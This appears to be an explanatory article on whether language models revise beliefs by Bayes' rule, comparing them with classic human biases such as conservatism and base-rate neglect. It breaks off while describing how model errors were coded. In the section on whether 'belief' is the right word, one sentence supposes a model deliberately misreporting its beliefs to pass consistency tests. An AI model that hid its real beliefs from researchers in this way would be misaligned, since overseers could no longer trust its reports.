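# Do Language Models Revise Beliefs Rationally? Tests Against Human Belief-Updating Biases

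## What is rational belief revision, and how do people depart from it?

Belief revision means changing how probable you think something is after learning something new. A doctor revises a diagnosis when a test result comes back, and a juror revises a view of the defendant as witnesses testify. Probability theory has an exact rule for such changes, called Bayes' rule. Psychologists have compared people's revisions with this rule since the 1960s, and people depart from it in several regular ways. Researchers have recently given the same tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from mostly human writing. How well these models revise matters because people already use them to weigh evidence. Most of the vocabulary in this research also comes from the human experiments.

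### Bayes' rule and the bookbag problem

Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses, A and B, is true. The prior is the probability a person gives to A before a piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Both are easier to handle as odds, the probability of A divided by the probability of B, so that a probability of 0.75 becomes odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

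posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if B is true. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the odds where they were. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

The weight of a piece of evidence is the change in log-odds it produces. For an ideal reasoner, this equals the log of the likelihood ratio, and the weights of independent pieces of evidence add up to the same total in any order.

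Ward Edwards, the psychologist who began this line of research with his student Lawrence Phillips, illustrated the rule with poker chips. One bag holds 70 per cent red chips and 30 per cent blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

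The prior odds are even. Each red chip multiplies them by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the four blues cancel four of the reds. That leaves odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, which is a posterior probability of 0.97. Most people's intuitive answer is around 0.7 or 0.8, as Benjamin reports in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2018), a survey of this literature.

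Philosophers give two main reasons for counting 0.97 as the right answer and, say, 0.73 as a mistake. One concerns betting. Suppose a person accepts, before the draw, that eight reds and four blues would make the probability of the mostly red bag 0.97, but will in fact say 0.73 after seeing them. A bookmaker sells this person, for 97 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the bag is mostly red, with a refund unless exactly eight reds turn up. If exactly eight do turn up, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 73 cents, which the person now thinks fair, and the person has lost 24 cents. A small side bet on whether exactly eight reds will turn up spreads that loss over every possible outcome, so the person is certain to lose about three cents. Philosophers call such a package of bets a Dutch book. Nobody can build one against a person who plans to revise by Bayes' rule and does so.

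The second reason is accuracy. The penalty for a stated probability is its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the bag is mostly red and 0 if it is not. Over many sets of draws that come out eight to four, answering 0.97 gives an average penalty of about 0.03, and answering 0.73 gives nearly three times as much.

### Conservatism and base-rate neglect

In 1980 the economist David Grether turned the rule into a regression, which researchers still use to measure how far people stray from it:

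log posterior odds = constant + evidence coefficient × log likelihood ratio + prior coefficient × log prior odds

For an ideal reasoner, the constant is 0 and both coefficients are 1. In the bookbag problem the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and the last term drops out. If the constant is also zero, a single answer is enough to calculate the evidence coefficient. An answer of 0.73 means odds of 2.7 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 0.99. Dividing that by the log likelihood ratio, 3.39, gives an evidence coefficient of about 0.3. An answer of 0.70 gives exactly one quarter, because 0.70 is the correct answer after a single red chip and the sample has a surplus of four.

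This is conservatism, which means revising a belief less than the evidence warrants (an evidence coefficient below 1). Some authors instead use the word for giving the prior too much weight relative to the evidence, which is a different claim. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, the online edition of a 1968 paper, Edwards (2013) estimated that people need roughly two to five observations to revise their beliefs as much as one observation warrants. Edwards thought the major cause was misaggregation, meaning that people understand what each chip indicates but fail to combine the evidence from several chips properly.

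Edwards's explanation, that people have trouble aggregating evidence, has some support. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky posed a similar problem with decks of cards in which two thirds of the cards carried one of two marks. They varied the size of the sample but kept its proportions fixed. For samples of 4 to 2, 8 to 4 and 40 to 20, the correct posteriors are 80, 94 and 99.9999 per cent, but the median answers were 68, 70 and 70. People seem to have answered from the proportion, although only the difference between the two counts matters. Benjamin's pooled analysis of 16 papers shows the same pattern less strongly. In problems with even priors, the average evidence coefficient, which would be 1 if people updated correctly, was 0.20. It was 0.38 in experiments that paid for accuracy and 0.70 when people saw only one chip. Edwards's explanation doesn't account for the shortfall with one chip,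 since there is nothing to aggregate. Another explanation is that people misjudge how samples behave. In a 1968 experiment, people's estimates of how often each possible sample would occur were too flat for the larger samples, and their posteriors mostly matched what those estimates implied.

Base-rate neglect concerns the other coefficient, the one on the prior. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972), 171 people read short personality sketches and gave the probability that each man was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half the participants believed that the sketches were drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other half believed that the proportions were reversed. Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a sketch of a careful man who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles, but the test does not require it. Both groups read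 the same sketch, so its likelihood ratio cancels when the odds from the group with many engineers are divided by the odds from the group with few. The result should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. The average answers were 55 per cent in the group with many engineers and 50 per cent in the group with few, which gives an odds ratio of 1.2. In Grether's terms, that is a prior coefficient of roughly 0.12.

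The participants could use base rates. When they knew nothing about a man, the two groups correctly answered 30 and 70 per cent. When they were given a sketch written to contain no clue about the man's profession, both groups answered 50 per cent. The uninformative sketch led them to ignore the base rates they had used without it.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) tested whether the vividness of the sketches was to blame by using problems made only of statistics. The best known is Kahneman and Tversky's Cab Problem. In a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are Blue and 15 per cent are Green, a witness to a night-time accident says the cab was Green. Tests show that the witness names either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. The prior odds for Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17 and the probability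 that the cab was Green is 41 per cent. The most common answer, and the median, was 80 per cent, which is the witness's accuracy with the base rate left out. About one person in ten answered close to 41 per cent. Bar-Hillel's explanation was that people leave out base rates because they seem irrelevant to the particular cab. Much of the neglect went away when a vaguer clue about the cab replaced the eyewitness.

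These findings are compatible with Edwards's, because the regression has separate coefficients for the prior and the evidence, and both can be below 1. For some years psychologists thought the findings conflicted, since people seemed to cling to their priors in one set of studies and neglect them in the other. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that man, as a judge of evidence, "is not Bayesian at all". The bookbag problem has even priors, so it gives no information about the prior coefficient. The Cab Problem has a strong prior that pulls against the evidence, which is when neglecting the prior distorts the answer most. With Benjamin's average coefficients, 0.70 for the evidence and 0.60 for the prior, the answer to the Cab Problem is 48 per cent. Someone with these coefficients would underweight the witness's testimony but still believe the witness too much, because they would underweight the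 base rate even more.

People can become less confident in a hypothesis after seeing evidence that supports it. In an experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, people began with a prior of 90 per cent for one of two hypotheses and then saw ten signals, each of which had a 60 per cent chance of matching the true hypothesis. When six of the ten signals favoured the leading hypothesis, the median estimate of its probability was 70 per cent, but the correct answer was 95 per cent. When seven favoured it, the median estimate was 85 per cent and the correct answer was 98 per cent.

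### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or accepting evidence in a way that favours the hypothesis already held. In a classic 1960 experiment on seeking evidence, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing triples of their own. The rule was that the numbers increase. Students who suspected "goes up by two" tended to try triples such as 8, 10, 12, were told each time that the triple fit, and confidently announced the wrong rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. Six of the 29 found the rule without first announcing a wrong one.

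In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested how 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty responded to evidence. Each participant saw two studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding the opposite. After reading only a brief summary of a study's result, both camps reported moving towards it. They then read about the study's methods, along with criticisms and replies. Those who disliked the conclusion found flaws in the study and returned to their earlier view, while those who liked it found the study convincing. By the end, both camps reported holding more extreme views than before.

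The polarisation result is famous, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Benjamin notes that later experiments do not always reproduce it, and that polarisation appears when people report how much their beliefs have changed but not when researchers compare beliefs stated before and after. Polarisation can also be rational. Suppose someone thinks, from past experience, that researchers who reach a certain political conclusion are often careless. That person has good reason to discount the next such study, and is also likely to have disagreed with its conclusion before the experiment began.

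This defence is less plausible for chips, since everybody knows how strong the evidence from a red chip is. Gordon Pitz and colleagues found in 1967 that people were less conservative about chips that supported the hypothesis they currently favoured than about chips that did not. After a single contrary chip, many people did not change their estimates, and some changed them in the wrong direction. In the regression, this is an evidence coefficient that depends on whether the evidence supports the favoured hypothesis. A follow-up by Pitz suggests that people were reluctant to be seen backing down, because the asymmetry almost vanished when they could no longer see their previous answer. Another laboratory got a contrary result with a similar comparison, so the motive is still a guess.

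### The order of the evidence

Because weights of evidence add, an ideal reasoner reaches the same conclusion whatever order the items arrive in. A person whose conclusion depends on the order shows an order effect, called primacy if early items count for more and recency if later ones do. Experiments with chips have found both, and each follows from a bias already described. If early chips lead a person to favour one hypothesis, confirmation bias helps preserve that belief, which produces primacy. Base-rate neglect produces recency because the posterior after each item becomes the prior for the next, and people underweight it each time. Benjamin puts the average prior coefficient in experiments of this kind at 0.88, which leaves the first of ten items with about a third of the weight of the last.

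Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn brought the scattered findings together in 1992 in a model of anchoring and adjustment. In one version, an unfavourable item removes a share of a person's current belief, and a favourable item closes a share of the remaining gap to certainty. If both shares are one half and the person starts at 0.5, good news followed by bad takes the belief up to 0.75 and then down to 0.375, while bad news followed by good takes it down to 0.25 and then up to 0.625. In both cases the final belief leans towards the item that came last. The model predicts this recency effect when people state a belief after every item, but predicts primacy when they hear a short series of simple items and answer only once, at the end.

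### Weak and strong signals

In the studies described so far, people mostly revised their beliefs too little, or revised them too far only because they neglected the prior. Overreaction to the evidence itself, meaning revising further than the evidence justifies, took longer to establish. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) gave an early hint of it, finding that conservatism shrank as each chip became less informative. Nobody tested whether this trend continued with very weak signals. In the 21 papers on simple two-bag problems that Benjamin had catalogued, every signal was right at least 60 per cent of the time.

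*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) filled the gap. Its 500 participants saw one card from one of two equally likely decks and stated how probable each deck was. The cards had 16 levels of strength, from pointing to the right deck just over 50 per cent of the time to doing so about 95 per cent of the time. People overreacted to cards below 60 per cent, and treated the weakest cards as if they were twice as strong as they were. They were conservative with cards above two thirds, as in the older experiments. The switch from overreaction to conservatism came at about 64 per cent. Base-rate neglect cannot explain these results, because the prior was fixed at even odds.

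The pattern fits the formula perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76, where strength is the size of the log likelihood ratio. A card that should take a person to 0.90 takes the average participant to about 0.83. These numbers come from one experiment, but the finding that "people are conservative" clearly depended partly on which chips psychologists chose to use.

### Are these really errors?

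The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that errors in these experiments often come from how the questions are posed rather than from faulty reasoning. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) revisited the engineers-and-lawyers problem and found that people came closer to Bayes' rule when they drew the sketches at random themselves instead of reading that someone else had done so. Gigerenzer and others later argued that people handle counts better than probabilities. The Cab Problem looks easier when stated in counts. Of 100 cabs, 15 are Green, and the witness calls 12 of them Green. The other 85 are Blue, and the witness calls 17 of them Green. So of the 29 cabs the witness would call Green, 12 are actually Green.

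A second objection is that people can give wrong answers and still be reasonable, because careful thought takes effort and perception is imprecise. Augenblick and Thaler's formula comes from a model of this sort, in which a person has only an imprecise sense of how strong a signal is and sensibly adjusts the estimate towards the strength that signals usually have. This makes weak signals seem stronger than they are and strong ones weaker, but the adjustment is good Bayesian practice given the imprecision. Other critics add that real events, unlike draws of chips, are rarely independent, so caution learned in everyday life may look like conservatism in the laboratory.

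The usual reply is that better conditions reduce the errors but do not eliminate them. A 2007 review by Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman concluded that this is true of base-rate neglect when information is given as counts. Paying people for accuracy does not remove the biases either, and experience generally only reduces them. Answers that blurred perception explains are still wrong. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before guessing, the participants bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones. The same paper reports that, outside the laboratory, prices in sports betting and stock-index options moved too much when news was weak and too little when it was strong.

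This reply seems right but incomplete. Someone who relies on another's judgment needs it to be correct, even if there is a good excuse for getting it wrong. The objection is stronger against the list of biases than against the standard, because one bias is easily mistaken for another. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) modelled many biases together and found only base-rate neglect in the group as a whole, though individuals differed widely.

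Bayes' rule also leaves some questions open, most importantly where the prior should come from. The 85 per cent in the Cab Problem is the right prior only if Blue and Green cabs have accidents at the same rate, so a person who thinks Blue drivers are more careful can start from a different prior without violating the rule. Two people with different priors can revise perfectly on the same evidence and still disagree. The rule does not supply the likelihood ratio either, and outside problems like drawing chips from a bag, this is often harder to find than the prior. To mark an answer wrong, an experimenter has to fix both numbers in the problem, as Edwards did, or find a comparison in which the unknown one cancels.

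## How are a model's beliefs measured and scored?

An experimenter who knows the correct answer to a problem still has to find out what the model believes. Edwards's participants stated a number, and psychologists mostly took that number to be the belief. With a language model, researchers can ask for a number, read the probabilities it computes while writing an answer, or look at the choices it makes, and these three measures often give different results.

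### Three ways to read a belief

Researchers can ask almost any model for a probability, but the answer is itself generated text, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that researchers know little about how models produce it. The number can also change when the question is repeated, and *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that it varied most for events of moderate probability, as people's answers do. Economists encourage people to answer honestly by paying for accuracy, but it is hard to offer a model a credible reward. Sometimes a model gives no number, as often happened when researchers asked for the probability that a patient had diabetes.

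Researchers can measure a model's belief from its token probabilities, without asking it to state how confident it is. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the prompt describes a patient and asks for T if the patient has diabetes and F if not. If the model gives T a probability of 0.6 and F a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, its belief that the patient has diabetes is scored as 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. These probabilities are unavailable for most commercial models, so researchers sometimes ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

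Token probabilities can also misrepresent a model's beliefs. A reasoning model usually writes its conclusion before giving its final answer, so the answer token can have a probability near 1 even when the evidence was closely balanced. With longer answers, the probability also depends on wording, because a model that favours Jane Austen may split its probability between "Jane Austen" and "Austen".

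Researchers have not settled whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better measure. A review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), concluded that stated confidence is less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reach opposite conclusions, and shows that which measure does better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. Verbal hedges such as "probably" are another option, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they are often better calibrated than other measures taken from a single answer.

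Choices, such as bets or diagnoses, are the most relevant measure if the model is going to act. But a choice depends on goals as well as beliefs. A doctor who thinks the risk of cancer is only 10 per cent may still order a scan for fear of missing it. A choice is also a coarse measure, since it shows only that the belief was strong enough to act on.

### Where the correct answer comes from

Researchers score a model's belief against a reference posterior. In the bookbag problem, this posterior comes from outside the model, because the experimenter has specified what is in the bags. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses a more complex problem of the same type, in which a model must identify an invented protein from laboratory measurements. The prompt gives the prior and the distribution of every measurement, so the correct posterior can be calculated.

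Real questions seldom come with a stated prior and likelihoods, but researchers can ask the model for its own, put them through Bayes' rule, and compare the result with the posterior the model gives directly. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) did this with medical records. The researchers showed seven models part of each patient's record and read off the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and read it off again. They also asked how probable the new measurements were if the patient had diabetes and if the patient did not. The root-mean-square difference between the calculated and direct posteriors ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such a gap shows that a model's four probabilities are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The likelihoods may be the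 least reliable, since putting a probability on a set of blood measurements is an odd task.

This second method tests only self-consistency, and a model can be self-consistent and wrong. For example, a version of the Cab Problem could leave out the proportions of cabs, so that the model has to estimate them. Suppose the model estimates that 50 per cent are Green, when the true figure is 15 per cent, and correctly puts the witness's accuracy at 80 per cent. Bayes' rule then multiplies even odds by 4, which gives an 80 per cent probability that the cab was Green. An answer of 80 per cent would be perfectly self-consistent, but the correct answer is 41 per cent. An answer of 45 per cent would be nearly right, but it would fail the self-consistency test by 35 points.

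A self-consistency score cannot replace a check on accuracy. In experiments with biased coins, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule and that their errors came mainly from bad priors. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) found that models often did better on a task when they updated by something like a rule of thumb than when the researchers applied Bayes' rule exactly to the models' own probabilities. The researchers concluded that those probabilities describe the world inaccurately. On the diabetes records, however, the calculated posterior predicted the diagnosis better than the direct answer for every model except GPT-4o.

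### Distances and correlations

The simplest score is the squared difference between the model's probability and the reference. With several hypotheses, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over hypotheses of reference probability × log(reference probability ÷ model's probability)

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. In the bookbag problem, where the correct answer is 0.97, an answer of 0.73 gives a divergence of about 0.2 in natural logarithms. An answer of exactly 1 makes it infinite, because it gives zero probability to a bag that is still possible. Filbry and colleagues replace zeros with one in a million, which lowers that score to about 0.3. That is still worse than the score for 0.73, as they intend, because they consider it worse in science to discard a hypothesis that is still possible than to be slow to discard one that has been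 ruled out.

A distance does not show whether a model moved too little or too far. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compare the movements themselves. For each pair of hypotheses and each piece of evidence, they calculate two quantities from the model's token probabilities:

expected update = log likelihood ratio

observed update = log posterior odds − log prior odds

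The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between a model's observed belief updates and the expected ones over many problems. For an ideal reasoner, the updates are equal and the coefficient is 1. The coefficient is 0 if the observed updates have no linear relation to the expected ones.

One of their problems concerns a speaker's favourite author. The researchers calculate the prior odds of Jane Austen against William Shakespeare from the probabilities the model assigns to the two names after "My favourite author is". They calculate the posterior odds the same way, but with text that first says the speaker prefers reading social observers. For the likelihoods, the text names the author first, and they measure the probability of the words "social observers".

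They ran 6,460 such comparisons, in ten categories, on models from five families. The models were all base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The coefficient was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model a hundred times larger. Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size.

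A correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always moved a tenth as far as it should would still score 1. The slope of the observed updates against the expected ones does measure size, and it corresponds to the evidence coefficient. It was below 1 for every model, and between 0.30 and 0.48 for the ten that Imran and colleagues describe in most detail. These low slopes are weak evidence of conservatism, meaning that the models underweight what they read. The slope also varied with how improbable the wording of the evidence was, and noise in the likelihoods would lower it too.

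The result on model size also depends on the score. A project summary on co-author Riccardo Campanella's website, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, uses the mean squared gap between expected and observed updates. By that measure, the larger models were further from Bayes' rule. Imran and colleagues give a good reason to prefer the correlation. A model that gave every token the same probability would have expected and observed updates of zero on every problem, so its error would be zero although it had learned nothing. Confident models make larger updates and so have more room for error. Still, a trend that reverses with the choice of score needs confirming on larger models and on the chat assistants that people use.

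### The martingale test

Another test checks whether a model's belief today equals the expected value of its belief tomorrow, as it would for an ideal reasoner. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale. The test doesn't require a correct answer or the model's likelihoods.

The Cab Problem shows why. Before the witness speaks, the probability that the cab was Green is 15 per cent. There is a 29 per cent chance that the witness will say Green, which would raise it to 41 per cent, and a 71 per cent chance that the witness will say Blue, which would lower it to 4 per cent. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 15 per cent. Someone who ignores the base rate would answer 80 per cent after "Green" and 20 per cent after "Blue". That person's expected belief is 37 per cent, so anyone could predict before the witness speaks that it will rise by 22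 points on average.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn the property into a regression over many questions:

change in belief = constant + M × prior belief

M should be 0 for an ideal reasoner. A positive M means that the higher a belief starts, the more it rises, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. They tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and scored how strongly it favoured the proposition. M was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for the Reddit opinions. An M of 0.10 means that a belief that starts 50 points higher than another gains five points more at each step.

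A model that never changed a belief would pass this test with a perfect score of 0. A model could also fail without updating irrationally, because the theorem concerns the average the reasoner expects, while the regression uses the average over real questions. If a model's first guesses were underconfident and reasoning moved them towards the truth, M would also be positive. This explanation looks weak for forecasts, because the set-ups with scores further from 0 also produced less accurate predictions. The researchers did not establish the same link for paper reviews.

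*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, so researchers can compute the probability of every answer exactly and don't need a judge. A model answered the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its beliefs drifted predictably in the early rounds, which they should not have done.

### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

All the tests built on a model's own numbers assume that those numbers belong together. Filbry and colleagues checked this by looking for Dutch books, the bets that guarantee a loss. They took forecasting questions about politics, markets and technology, and wrote 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules:

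- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.
- If one event includes another, it must be at least as probable.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule showed violations in more than half the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 per cent chance to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88 per cent chance to there being none. These should add up to 100 per cent but add up to 123, so someone betting on them would pay $1.23 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return exactly $1. The model also gave Nvidia's share price an 80 per cent chance of closing below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90 per cent chance of closing below $140, although any close below $140 is also below $150.

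Within a single conversation, the failures mostly disappeared. The failure rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google. The third model, Qwen 2.5, also improved.

The high rates somewhat overstate how inconsistent the models are, because any deviation counted, even one percentage point. The models' answers also involved some random sampling, so the same question could get two different numbers even with identical wording. And a few pairs were not quite equivalent. Courts can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's 70 per cent for "block" and 60 per cent for "strike down" may not be an error. But rounding and randomness can hardly explain a total of 123 per cent.

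The low rates are also less reassuring than they look, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35 per cent only has to subtract it from 100 to stay consistent. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that carries over between conversations. If experimenters ask for the prior and the posterior in separate conversations, part of the mismatch may be noise, but if they ask for both in one, the model can make its numbers agree.

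### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Pal and colleagues also had models bet on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model that gives an event a 60 per cent chance when the market price implies 40 per cent should bet that the event will happen. Each model bet on the side its belief favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their beliefs in a majority of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a coin toss, so the rules of betting do not explain these results. The instructions described the market as fair, and a model that took this to mean that the price was right would have had no reason to prefer either side. However, the models mostly chose the same side when the researchers changed the goal they told them to maximise, so the bets were not arbitrary.

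Researchers can infer a model's belief from its bet only if they know what the model is trying to achieve. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised tests that require no assumption about the model's goal. Their four diagnosis problems covered heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They asked the model for a probability in one conversation and, in another, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

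Their main test checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. For example, a model might give many patients the same 30 per cent risk of heart disease but diagnose it in only some of them. If the 30 per cent reflects all the model's information about these patients, those it diagnoses should be ill no more often than the rest. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the test, but the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5. Rounding might explain some of this. If a model gives "30 per cent" for any risk from 26 to 34 per cent, its decisions can still separate the higher risks from the lower.

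The other test checks whether decisions shift consistently as the stated risk rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six were inconclusive, and in one, Llama on fever, the decisions broke the pattern. Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily have coherent probabilities, so a model's probabilities need to be checked separately for agreement with its actions and with the probability axioms.

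### Is "belief" the right word?

He and colleagues say that they use the word "belief" loosely and take no position on whether models hold beliefs as people do. Most of this research can do the same, because how much "belief" has to mean depends on the test. When the reference posterior comes from outside the model, "belief" need only mean "answer". For example, a model that answers 80 per cent in the Cab Problem is wrong regardless of what happens inside it.

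Self-consistency tests and the martingale test need a further assumption because they compare numbers read at different moments. Both numbers must describe one state that evidence has changed. The Dutch-book results suggest that this assumption is reasonable within a conversation but doubtful between conversations. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes how the internal state can drift even within a conversation while the answers stay consistent.

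A stated probability can predict what a model will do only if it also guides the model's choices. Evidence from Yamin and colleagues imperfectly supports this link for the strongest models they tested. Their tests can show that a stated probability is not the belief behind a model's decisions, but they cannot prove that it is, because a model capable of deliberately misreporting its beliefs could pass them.

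## Do models weigh base rates against new evidence correctly?

Conservatism and base-rate neglect are both failures to balance prior beliefs against new evidence. The best models of 2024 weighed the two almost correctly when a problem stated every number and they could write out the calculation. Their results were worse, or are harder to interpret, when they had to answer immediately or supply the numbers themselves.

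### The bingo cage problem

The most direct comparison between models and people uses an experiment from the 1990s. Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether, the economist who devised the evidence and prior coefficients, showed students a few balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and asked which cage they came from. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) gave the same problems to several of OpenAI's GPT models and reanalysed the students' answers.

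In one version, cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B holds three of each. The experimenter rolls a ten-sided die and uses cage A if it shows 1, 2 or 3, so the prior for A is 0.3. The experimenter then draws six balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets four N and two G. This is exactly what cage A contains, so anyone who judges by resemblance will choose A. The calculation favours B:

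probability of these draws from A = (2/3)^4 × (1/3)^2 = 0.0219

probability of these draws from B = (1/2)^6 = 0.0156

likelihood ratio = 0.0219 ÷ 0.0156 = 1.40

posterior odds = 1.40 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 0.60

Odds of 0.60 mean a probability of 0.38 that the balls came from A. The cages are so alike that the sample favours A only weakly, and the prior outweighs it.

Mu and colleagues score each subject by efficiency, which is the subject's chance of choosing the right cage divided by an ideal reasoner's chance. In this example, choosing A wins 38 per cent of the time and choosing B wins 62 per cent, so choosing A has an efficiency of 60 per cent. If the prior had been 0.4, the posterior for A would have been 0.48. Choosing A would still have been a mistake, but its efficiency would have been 94 per cent. A simple accuracy score, the share of choices that match the ideal reasoner's, would treat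 the two mistakes as equally bad.

A subject can have an efficiency above 90 per cent while severely neglecting base rates, so accuracy is the better measure of that neglect. An ideal reasoner picks the right cage only about 70 per cent of the time, so a subject who tossed a coin would have an efficiency of 71 per cent. If the experiment's four priors (0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7) came up equally often, a subject who ignored them and always chose the cage that fitted the sample better would have an efficiency of about 95 per cent but an accuracy of only about 74 per cent.

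### How people weigh the prior

The 79 students who did this version at the University of Wisconsin had an average efficiency of 96.5 per cent and an accuracy of 82 per cent. In a similar experiment in California, 221 students had an efficiency of 93 per cent, and paying them for correct answers made almost no difference.

These averages combine people with opposite biases. Mu and colleagues fitted Grether's regression, with an added term for random error, to the Wisconsin choices and found three types of student. About 32 per cent gave the prior and the sample nearly equal weight. Another 44 per cent gave the sample about 1.8 times the weight of the prior, which is base-rate neglect. The remaining 24 per cent, whom Mu and colleagues call conservative, gave the prior more weight than the sample.

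The three types still had similar efficiencies, of about 99, 95 and 96 per cent respectively. Giving the sample 1.8 times the weight of the prior doesn't change the answer in the example above. It does when the prior is 0.4, but the two cages are then almost equally probable, so choosing the less probable one only slightly lowers the chance of being right.

Choices also reveal only the ratio of the two coefficients. If a student halved both the evidence and prior coefficients, every belief would move closer to 50 per cent, but the same cage would remain more probable. So an experiment can detect conservatism, in the sense of moving too little, only if subjects state a probability rather than just make a choice.

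In experiments published in 2009, Charles Holt and Angela Smith showed students up to four draws from one of two cups and asked for the probability that the marbles came from the first cup. The first cup held two light marbles and one dark, and the second held the reverse. The payment scheme rewarded honest answers. Mu and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the 22 students in the laboratory had coefficients statistically indistinguishable from 1, although their answers were noisy. The others gave the prior more weight than the evidence. In an online version, no participants had coefficients indistinguishable from 1. About 62 per cent gave the prior too much weight, and 38 per cent gave the evidence too much. The mix of biases can evidently differ a good deal between experiments, even when the problem is the same.

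### What the GPT models got wrong

Mu and colleagues treated each version of GPT as a school and each temperature setting as a student. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. They described the cages, the die and the draws in the prompt, and invited the model to explain its reasoning in steps. The table gives the results as percentages. The last row shows how much of the variation in the stated probabilities is explained by the correct probabilities.

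| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cage: efficiency | 84.9 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Choosing a cage: accuracy | 59.4 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| Stating a probability: efficiency | 75.0 | 93.0 | 99.4 | 96.0 |
| Stating a probability: accuracy | 58.1 | 84.0 | 98.2 | 87.4 |
| Stating a probability: variation accounted for | 0.7 | 41.8 | 88.0 | 63.5 |

GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students, and the probabilities it stated were almost unrelated to the correct ones. GPT-4 came close to the students at choosing cages, and GPT-4o beat them on both tasks. Mu and colleagues call GPT-4o's performance superhuman, which fits the second task better than the first, where its lead in efficiency was one point. In a smaller test, o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, reached an efficiency close to 100 per cent. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they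 could write out a full calculation, while the original experiments tested how well untrained students judge by instinct.

Mu and colleagues used the written answers to identify where the models went wrong. They had another OpenAI model, o3-mini, mark 500 answers from each version for nine possible errors, and they checked 50 from each by hand.

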